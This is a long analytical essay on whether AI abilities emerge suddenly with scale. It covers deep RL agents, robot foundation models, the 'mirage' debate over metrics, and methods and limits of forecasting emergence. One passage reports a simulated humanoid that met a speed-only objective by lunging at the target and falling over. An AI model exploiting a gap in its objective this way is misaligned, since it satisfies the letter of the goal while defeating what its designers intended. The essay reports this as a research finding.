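Layers run in sequence, so adding one gives the network another step of computation, while widening a layer only lets it do more within a step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, including many in physics and sequential decision making, are inherently serial, and that no amount of parallel work can replace the missing steps. For example, ten people can't predict where a billiard ball will be after ten bounces by each calculating one bounce at the same time, because each bounce depends on the one before it.

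Wang and colleagues have some evidence that fits this. In a maze where the ant must first walk away from its goal, the 4-layer critic seems to rate positions by straight-line distance to the goal, and it rates those near the start highly despite the wall between them and the goal. The 64-layer critic's ratings follow the shape of the maze.

They also found that depth improves the data an agent collects. In one experiment, one agent explored while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from its records without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. An agent that never gets out of the first corridor collects no data about the second, so a small improvement in skill can give it a lot of new experience to learn from. That feedback may partly explain why the gains were so abrupt.

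These results may not extend to language models. Large language models were already far deeper than the usual robot controllers, so the study partly shows robot control catching up. Language models can also perform more sequential steps without more layers by writing out their reasoning. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can chain together up to 100,000 layers' worth of steps. The simulated humanoid can't do this. It chooses each action from its current state and goal in a single pass through the network, so a shortage of layers is likely to hurt it more.

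The gains from depth also depend on where the data comes from. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on fixed datasets, depth helped little, and in two of three environments performance dropped drastically between 4 and 64 layers. A language model's first round of training also uses data the model had no part in gathering. If the gains carry over to language models at all, they are probably more relevant to the reinforcement learning in post-training, which uses the model's own attempts. Extra layers can even harm a small language model. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that, at a width of 512, models with 16 layers had a lower loss than models with 24. It uses "critical depth" for the point beyond which more layers make things worse, which is nearly the opposite of what Wang and colleagues mean by the term.

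### What depth needed, and what could replace it

Adding layers alone would not have worked, so Wang and colleagues also used residual connections, which add each block's result to its input, and layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values within a stable range. They transformed each layer's output with a smooth activation function called Swish. Performance was much worse without layer normalisation, and depth helped far less with the more common ReLU activation.

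The learning algorithm mattered just as much. The standard alternatives use temporal-difference learning, in which a network adjusts its estimate of future reward to agree with its slightly later estimate. In the same study, these methods gained nothing from more than four layers. Other studies of temporal-difference learning found similar limits. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that enlarged critics, the networks that estimate future reward, deteriorated badly, and that changing the network's connections during training scaled better. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), adding a third stage of layers brought almost no improvement.

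All this counts against the strict reading of "without new methods". A laboratory that had kept the usual recipe and added layers would have concluded that depth was useless. But every ingredient was at least three years old by 2025, so nobody had to invent anything, and once the recipe was in place, depth alone produced the jumps. Someone who holds the middle or the loose reading can reasonably claim the result as support, but would have to admit that the jumps came only after researchers had found the right combination.

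Later experiments suggest that the critical depth depends on the method as well as the task. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, had the critic judge three actions in a row instead of one. With that change, a 2-layer network did as well on Ant Hardest Maze as a 16-layer network without it. *ANCRe* (2026) reports that 16 layers matched or beat 64 on four tasks when the network in the contrastive setup learned its own shortcuts between layers. In the original study too, a standard temporal-difference algorithm with an ordinary small network did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agent on Humanoid U-Maze, the task with the critical depth of 64, and it trained in 3 hours instead of 47.

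No shallow network could have kept up if these tasks had required 16 or 64 steps in sequence, so some of the added depth must have been making up for weaknesses in the method. This is mildly encouraging for believers in scale, because size can sometimes substitute for an idea nobody has had yet. But a better idea can also get the same result with much less compute. Scale and better ideas can work together too, since Korniak and colleagues found that their version matched or beat the original at every depth on the Humanoid task.

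Independent confirmation is still partial. *Three Steps at a Time* shares two authors with the 1,000-layer study. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different group, but it takes most of its contrastive scores from Wang and colleagues instead of rerunning the experiments. Its own method, which trains the critic to predict when the agent will reach the goal, does show the same pattern. On one arm task, performance jumped between 4 and 8 layers. On long, stable locomotion tasks, the method at 32 layers scored two to eight times as high as the 64-layer contrastive agent.

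Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also ran the experiment that bears most directly on robustness. They first trained the humanoid only to reach its target as quickly as possible. Its success rate rose from below 40% at 4 layers to 100% at 32, but it had learned to lunge at the target at full speed and fall over on arrival. It spent almost no time standing at the goal at any depth. When they changed the objective to require the robot to stay at the target for 32 consecutive steps, it learned to slow down and keep its balance, and deeper networks did this better. More depth improved the robot's performance on the specified objective but didn't add stability when the objective left it out.

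Wang and colleagues ran one test of generalisation. They trained the ant on trips of at most 3 units, then tested it on longer ones. The 4-layer agent managed only the easiest, at 4 units, while the 64-layer agent sometimes completed the hardest, at about 6. This is evidence that depth can help an agent go beyond its training. But an agent that succeeds only sometimes is not robust, and the whole study took place in simulation. It also did not test the trained humanoid on a slippery floor or with a weak motor.

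### Claims about physical robots

Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) did test their controller on real robots, but they scaled the variety of bodies it trained on rather than the size of the network. They trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs. It then worked on the real robots without further training, including some whose joints they had restricted. Coping with an altered body is robustness in the proper sense, and here it came with varied training.

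The boldest claims of a sudden jump in physical robots come from a company, Generalist AI, reporting on its own products. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a "phase transition" in which models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as they took in more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company measured this by the models' error in predicting the next action on a task held out of training. That measure is closer to a language model's loss than to a robot's success at a job, and the result shows a small model reaching its limit rather than a large one suddenly acquiring an ability. With more training data, by contrast, the company found that error fell along a smooth power law.

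The next model, GEN-1, looks more like a sudden gain in reliability. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported that the model averaged 99% success on a selection of tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%. At servicing robot vacuum cleaners, success rose from 50% to 99%. The two announcements were five months apart, so a customer could fairly call this a jump. But besides almost doubling its training data, to more than half a million hours, and using more compute, the company had added new techniques for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the model. It also says that some tasks it attempted did not reach 99%. Robots can therefore become much more reliable quite quickly, at least on simple tasks, but we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from scale.

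In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported something very like GPT-3's few-shot learning. It says that a robot shown a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds can then do the task itself 59% of the time, averaged over ten short tasks such as opening a jar. The company says that it did not train the model for this and was surprised that it worked. It also says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from ordinary fine-tuning, and it credits some of the model's progress to changes in the architecture and algorithms. There was some warning that the ability might appear. As training went on, the number of adjustments the model needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and then to one, and the company then tried making none.

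## The case that the jumps lie in the measurement

Generalist AI had some warning of its robots' new ability because it had tracked how many adjustments the model needed to learn a task, as well as whether the robot succeeded. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many seemingly sudden abilities of language models would also have looked gradual with a finer score. They say the models improve steadily, and the jump appears when the scoring gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer.

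### How a steady gain becomes a steep one

Suppose that a question has an answer ten tokens long, and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. Lambert's formula for long tasks then applies again, with p as the chance of getting each token right and k as the number of tokens:

P = p^k

It explains why there can seem to be nothing before the jump:

| Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
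|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

On a test of 100 questions, a model in either of the first two rows would most likely score zero. A researcher who tested only those two would conclude that they were equally good, although the better one made a fifth fewer errors. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, and count it as a second cause of apparent jumps. A third cause is that researchers usually have only a few large models to test, so few points fall on the steep part of the curve.

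The same arithmetic applies to jobs with many steps. An agent that gets 98% of steps right will finish a 50-step job 36% of the time. At 99.5% it will finish 78% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time.

But all-or-nothing grading can't explain everything about a jump. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. A whole answer of k tokens is then right with probability

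P = exp(−k · (N/c)^α)

Multiplying by k has the same effect as making c larger. On the usual chart, which has a logarithmic scale for model size, a longer answer therefore gives the same curve moved to the right, so the rise comes later but is no steeper. Its steepness depends on how fast the loss on that task falls. If that loss halves with each tenfold increase in scale, the score for whole answers can rise by at most 25 points per tenfold increase, however long the answers are. If it falls by only 11%, Kaplan and colleagues' figure for the overall loss, the score can rise by at most about 4 points.

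The grading made the improvement in three-digit addition look more sudden than it was, but it didn't create the improvement. Besides the rise from 8% to 80%, Krakauer and colleagues report 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% mean the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That rise looks much less sudden, but it is still large and far faster than the overall loss would suggest.

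### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which outside researchers could use in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits and only an exact match counted as correct, accuracy jumped at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

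They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact matches. Its successes had been too rare for a short test to detect. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in arithmetic, although four models are few for establishing a smooth curve, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next.

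Other developers had not released the models behind most claims of emergence, so Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They used a measure that compares the total change in performance across a family of models with the typical change from one size to the next. Its value is high when there is one big step among many small ones. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods, at most 5 showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two methods: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the option the model rates most probable is right and 0 otherwise.

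The 92% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the tasks use those two methods. The researchers ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were available. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that with so many tasks, scoring methods and model families, a few combinations may look like jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they give multiply to about 88,000. The point holds either way.)

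Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

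These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced all the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further than the evidence supports in telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

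### When partial credit is no use

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some abilities that jump under exact match improve smoothly under another score. He doesn't think this makes the abilities less important, because exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it's still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

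This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the jumps don't matter, but it doesn't address whether they are predictable, which Wei treats as a separate question. He says that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In the tests he and his colleagues ran, the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance, but they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise.

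Wei also gives counterexamples. When models transliterate words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink as the models grow, which all-or-nothing grading cannot explain. On other tasks, he finds that scores giving some partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. This second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because some scores that seem lenient are quite harsh. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a common translation score based on matching runs of up to four words. A perfect three-word answer gets zero because it contains no run of four.

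The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking: Fundamental, Mirage, or both?* He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Her success is real, and a coach who measured the height of her jumps would have predicted it.

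Barak worries that for many real tasks we don't have a way to measure partial progress. Reasoning usually takes several successive steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest, so p^k applies. But we may not know how to divide a task into steps until something has solved it. A developer could then predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

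He and his colleagues found an example when they trained networks to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant positions had been growing more gradually. Someone could have tracked those weights, but only if they already knew which positions mattered. This point is probably the most important reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, because it is consistent with their experiments and still explains why the next jump might surprise us.

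### Thresholds that survive a finer score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dispute the finding itself in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's scores on 12 sets of questions with its loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

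On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four, MMLU and C-Eval, were collections of exam questions, and the other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

To check whether the grading was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the exams with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, also stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to the threshold. The second, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option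 A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear by using Brier scores. If those scores were divided by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the jumps reappear. Havlík concludes that any score, continuous or not, has to be compared with the score from guessing.

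This is the best evidence that some thresholds are more than a product of grading, and it has independent support. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports emergence under continuous scores on MMLU and a test of common sense. It also finds, using another family of models in three sizes, that tasks emerged at a consistent loss regardless of model size.

The result has limits, however. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only for the two exams, so p^k might still account for the word problems. The threshold may also depend on the form of the question. In one training run that *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes, a model became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. Part of the threshold on MMLU could therefore come from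 learning how to answer an exam. (On the other hand, a multiple-choice reading test in Du and colleagues' study showed no threshold. They think MMLU is simply harder.)

Even if the threshold is real, a model that has just crossed it does only slightly better than guessing, because scores climbed gradually as loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may have no further tipping points. They also warn that losses from different training texts can't be compared directly, so another laboratory couldn't simply watch for its own loss to reach 2.2.

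### Jumps inside smooth averages

Later work found that a flat average score may hide large changes on different groups of questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they got worse at the hard questions before getting better, while on the easy ones they got better, then worse, then steadily better. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to recover. Tracking the two groups separately would have shown changes well before the jump.

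Chance differences between training runs can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds. On some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that learned the ability and a group that didn't, with few in between. The odds of learning it changed gradually with scale. Suppose one run in ten learns a skill at one size and nine in ten at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably report a sudden new ability, while one who trains 50 will report a rising success rate. The same pattern appeared under continuous loss measures, so grading is not the cause.

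*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives an example from Pythia, a family of open models, with ten runs at each size using different random seeds. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different points in training. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once gets just one of the possible outcomes, by chance. Its customers therefore experience a real jump, even if the probability of learning the task changed smoothly.

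Measurement can also make abrupt changes look smooth. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on a million individual tokens, each in its own context, during training. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a fairly short period and then stayed low. Different tokens dropped at very different times, so the total fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports much the same, and adds that even the loss on a single example can combine several breakthroughs. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the error per token falls smoothly, which may be true of the average but false of most individual tokens.

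Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have observed one of these reorganisations. They trained a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. Between steps 230 and 250, several statistics of its output shifted together, though the loss curves showed no sign of the change. The average length of its correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then fell sharply. Early on it mostly wrote "y", then briefly "yo", then "you".

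Hong and Hong offer this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, since they used continuous measures and several of those measures agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated all the measures from the same generated text, and most of them will change at once when a model starts writing longer words. The change may also have been less abrupt than they suggest. They describe correct words as still scattered in the snapshot at step 300, and the growth in correct vocabulary sped up between steps 250 and 400. Most importantly, they studied one model over time. An ability that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as models get larger, so the study adds little to the case that more scale will bring new abilities.

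*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which ones reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. This seems right, because grading explains much of the sharpness of jumps in exact-match arithmetic but doesn't explain the thresholds on exams or the differences between seeds.

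### What it means for robust and autonomous systems

Jobs with many steps look more like exact-match arithmetic than like MMLU. If an agent's error rate per step falls steadily from 2% to 0.1%, a company that needs 50-step jobs done properly nine times out of ten will find the agent useless for most of that improvement, and then suddenly worth buying. So the argument from emergence could be right that competence will seem to arrive suddenly, even if nothing sudden happens inside the model.

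If the measurement view is right, errors should already be falling before a jump appears in the scores, so believers in scale can't treat a flat line as a jump that hasn't happened yet. If an agent's error rate on reworded requests or broken tools has hardly changed over several increases in scale, this view gives no reason to expect that the next increase will fix it. But an agent that finishes almost none of its long jobs may still be improving quickly, so sceptics can't conclude from its low completion rate that scaling isn't helping.

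So we should be able to see progress toward robustness by counting errors per step under changed conditions, instead of waiting for finished jobs. If an agent gets through 3,000 steps without a mistake, which is only 60 jobs of 50 steps each, and its errors are independent, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1% per step. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found consistent improvements in small models, which rarely succeed, that ordinary tests had missed. Other researchers are trying to use such measures to make forecasts.

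An average error rate could still mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump by using a continuous score, grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model. The same checks make sense for a claim of steady progress. The agent that misreads American dates might make fewer errors every year on everything else, but a company with only American invoices would see no improvement.

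## The case that the timing of a jump cannot be predicted

Even if some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, whatever the choice of score, it doesn't follow that robustness or autonomy will appear with the next tenfold increase in compute. Either might take four such increases, or more than anyone can pay for. This objection is awkward for believers in sudden jumps because it starts from their own premise. The first property on Jason Wei's list is that nobody can easily predict an emergent ability from smaller models. If that is true, nobody has good grounds for saying that a jump is near.

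### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In an early paper on the problem, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that developers can predict a large model's average loss quite precisely, but not which specific things the model will be able to do. They worked at Anthropic, and several of them had helped to discover the scaling laws.

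Their first example is three-digit addition, on which the largest GPT-3 model reached 80% accuracy. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, across several orders of magnitude of size. A researcher forecasting from those scores would have found no reason in them to expect the next thirtyfold increase in size to improve accuracy more than earlier increases had.

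In two further examples, performance rose at different model sizes. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A family of Google models that wrote computer programs barely improved as their size grew by two orders of magnitude, but when it doubled from 68 billion parameters to 138 billion, the share of their programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%. Knowing when one ability appeared therefore doesn't help much in predicting when the next will. Du and colleagues did find that four sets of questions shared a threshold in loss, but only by training models past it.

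Ganguli and colleagues explain the contrast with an analogy to weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so a skill can appear while the average loss hardly moves, as in Gwern's example of the pronouns.

A finished model can have an ability that nobody knows about. People can type anything into a language model, and developers test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. The date of a jump therefore depends partly on when somebody thinks to look for it.

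### How far ahead forecasts have reached

Researchers have since tried to make better predictions, and their success depends mostly on whether current models can already do the task a little. If they can, researchers can extrapolate from the trend in their scores. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 forecast the model's performance on coding problems this way, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* credits it with predicting across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. But trends can mislead, as on the tasks Wei describes where scores fell before they rose. Extending the early part of those curves would have predicted a further decline.

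If every current model is still guessing, there is no slope to extend. Charlie Snell and three colleagues at Berkeley, who wrote the fine-tuning study, took on this harder case. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, and they noticed that it brings the threshold within reach of weaker models. They turned this into a forecasting method:

1. Take a model that is still guessing, along with copies saved earlier in its training, which serve as weaker models.
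2. Fine-tune each copy several times, using a different number of examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise. With more examples, the rise begins in weaker models.
4. Extend that trend back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of where models without fine-tuning will begin to improve.

They describe the score with a bent line,

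score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss after its first round of training, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the threshold and A is the slope beyond it. The threshold shifts with the number of examples, D, according to

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that they fit to the results.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The 3-billion-parameter version scored at or near chance on four tasks that the larger versions could do. Using only this small model, they predicted the threshold for each task to within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the copies saved later in its training to see how early they could have made the prediction.

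Converting the results to calendar time requires a growth rate for compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years (ln 10 / ln 5).

| Task | Furthest successful forecast | Orders of magnitude | Warning at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
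| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times the compute | 0.63 | 11 months |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 0.59 | 10 months |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 0.36 | 6 months |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 0.28 | 5 months |

None of these forecasts reached a full order of magnitude. The test for success was also fairly generous. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, bringing a loss of 1.8 down by 0.1 takes about three times the compute, so a forecast could pass and still be wrong by most of the distance it covered. (In the main tests, the errors were well below the limit.)

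The method also requires somebody to name the ability in advance and collect training examples of it, typically at least a few hundred. This is easy for exam questions but harder for an agent's ability to recover from a broken tool in the middle of a two-week job, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective where an agent has to combine many skills. The threshold also depends on the training data, so a forecast that an ability will arrive at a certain amount of compute relies on assumptions about the data too. A second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed only in the text it was trained on, began to improve on MMLU earlier than the first, as the method had predicted.

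The fine-tuning study mentions other ways to predict a jump. One is to look inside the network for changes that come before it, and another is to use finer scores, as Hu and colleagues did. A third, introduced in 2024 as observational scaling laws, is to look for correlations across many existing model families, so that a forecast doesn't have to depend on one. These could complement fine-tuning, but the study still calls predicting emergence an unsolved problem.

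*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, also led by Nicholas Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably along a smooth trend. The others may improve suddenly, get worse with scale, or get worse and then better. Someone who picked a new task at random and extrapolated from the results so far could easily be wrong more often than right.

### Trouble with the curve itself

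Even forecasts of loss have a limited range. Lourie and colleagues found that researchers could learn about large models from very small ones, starting at 4 million parameters, if they tuned the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) carefully enough. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. They fitted the law to models of up to 34 million parameters, and it held at 268 million, which is about eight times the size, or some 60 times the compute if the training text grows in proportion.

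It broke down at sizes further from the data. Several estimates of the law, each from a different sample of 128 training runs at each size, agreed near the data and then drifted apart. This was mainly because they implied quite different values for the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale can remove. In one comparison of two network designs, the winner at very large sizes depended on whether the two were assumed to share the same irreducible loss. The data couldn't show whether they did, because every model's loss was still far above the irreducible level.

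Lourie and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, treat a model's loss as a guide to its abilities, so long as the training data stays the same. But to forecast when an ability will appear, one would have to know both the loss at which it appears and the compute needed to reach that loss. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small error in forecasting the loss leads to a large error in forecasting the compute. If the loss forecast is 1% too low, Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that reaching that loss will take about 22% more compute than expected. If the forecast is 5% too low, reaching that loss will take nearly three times as much compute as expected.

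Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a similar warning in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). She calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, but devotes a section to how tricky they are to fit in practice. According to Sina Tech's *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of the essay, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger and train them on only about 1.8 times as much text. A later DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, found that this left large models badly undertrained and recommended increasing both at the same rate, or a little over threefold each for ten times the compute. Both groups found smooth power laws but disagreed about what a developer should do next. Weng adds that researchers have to study separately whether a lower loss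 from the first round of training leads to better results after post-training. Today's agents get a lot of post-training, which is another reason the loss curve may not predict their abilities.

Outsiders often can't check the fits either. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which described their trends with a power law, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

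### When the same recipe gives different results

All these methods assume that an ability appears at a definite size. Work on random seeds by Zhao and colleagues suggests that near the threshold there may not be one. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer models, however wide, were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums. When the researchers added layers one at a time, some runs first succeeded at three layers, but most runs succeeded only with considerably larger models.

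The skill therefore had two thresholds, the size at which a model can learn it and the size at which a model usually does, and a single run at each size isn't enough to distinguish them. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost linearly, using the same data and settings for both.

They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and retrained it on mixtures of news and exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero on MMLU because they couldn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at the guessing level or above. Above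 20%, all 80 runs scored roughly at the guessing level or higher. In a version three times the size, all runs reached that level with only 10%.

The models were small and only partly retrained, and those in the successful runs had mostly learned to answer a multiple-choice question with one of the choices. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see how much its abilities vary. But in these experiments, luck mattered most near the threshold, which is the range forecasters care most about, and much less once a model was well past it.

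### The charge that the claim cannot be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that believers in scale mostly aren't claiming anything, because they can't say when a jump will come. They separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to refute, since the loss might stop falling, but they find it uninteresting because nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong hypothesis is interesting, but it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If the next model fails to become robust, a believer can always say that it wasn't big enough, so no result could count against the hypothesis.

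Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with emergence in cognitive science, where researchers start from abilities people are known to have and try to explain how simpler parts produce them. Such an explanation can turn out to be wrong, but no result could disprove the prediction that larger models may do something new at some point. They ask researchers to predict exact abilities, test them with a variety of scores, and publicly register their predictions and methods before running the experiment.

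The objection succeeds against the argument from emergence as people usually make it. When Nando de Freitas declared the game over, he didn't give a date or an amount of compute. Believers can't be expected to name the exact model in which robustness will appear, but they can repair the argument by giving a range of dates or compute, so that evidence can count for or against their prediction.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that an agent will become robust, by some agreed test, at a threshold within the next three tenfold increases in compute, and considers each increase equally likely to reach it. Imagine six tickets in a hat, with one marked "first", one "second", one "third", and three "not in this range". The chance that the first increase will be enough is one in six. If the agent fails the test after that increase, the "first" ticket is removed. Two of the five remaining tickets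 name an increase, so the chance that the second or third will be enough is now two in five.

| Tenfold increases without success | Chance that the threshold is still ahead in the range | Chance that the next increase reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% |
| One | 40% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 25% |
| Three | 0% | 0% |

At fivefold growth a year, the three increases would be complete after about 1.4, 2.9 and 4.3 years. After the third, the claim will have either come true or been refuted, so it meets the test that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin set.

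The two columns move in opposite directions at first. After each failure, this person should be less confident that the threshold exists but more confident that the next step will reach it. The same table therefore supports both the sceptic's claim that the failures have weakened the case and the believer's claim that the next increase is more likely to succeed than the last one was.

Random seeds make the updating slower. Suppose a model past the threshold shows the ability in only half of training runs, and developers train one model at each step. The chance of success at the first step is about 8%. A failure lowers the belief in a threshold from 50% to about 45%, instead of 40%, because the model may have been big enough but trained with an unlucky seed.

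The range matters more than anything else in the calculation. Someone who spreads the same 50% over ten orders of magnitude gives the threshold only a 5% chance of falling in the next one, and after three failures still believes there is a 41% chance that it lies ahead. Testing all ten would take about 14 years at the present rate of growth. Neither the scaling laws nor the record of past jumps determines whether the range should be three or ten, and people who disagree about the next step often do so because they assume different ranges.

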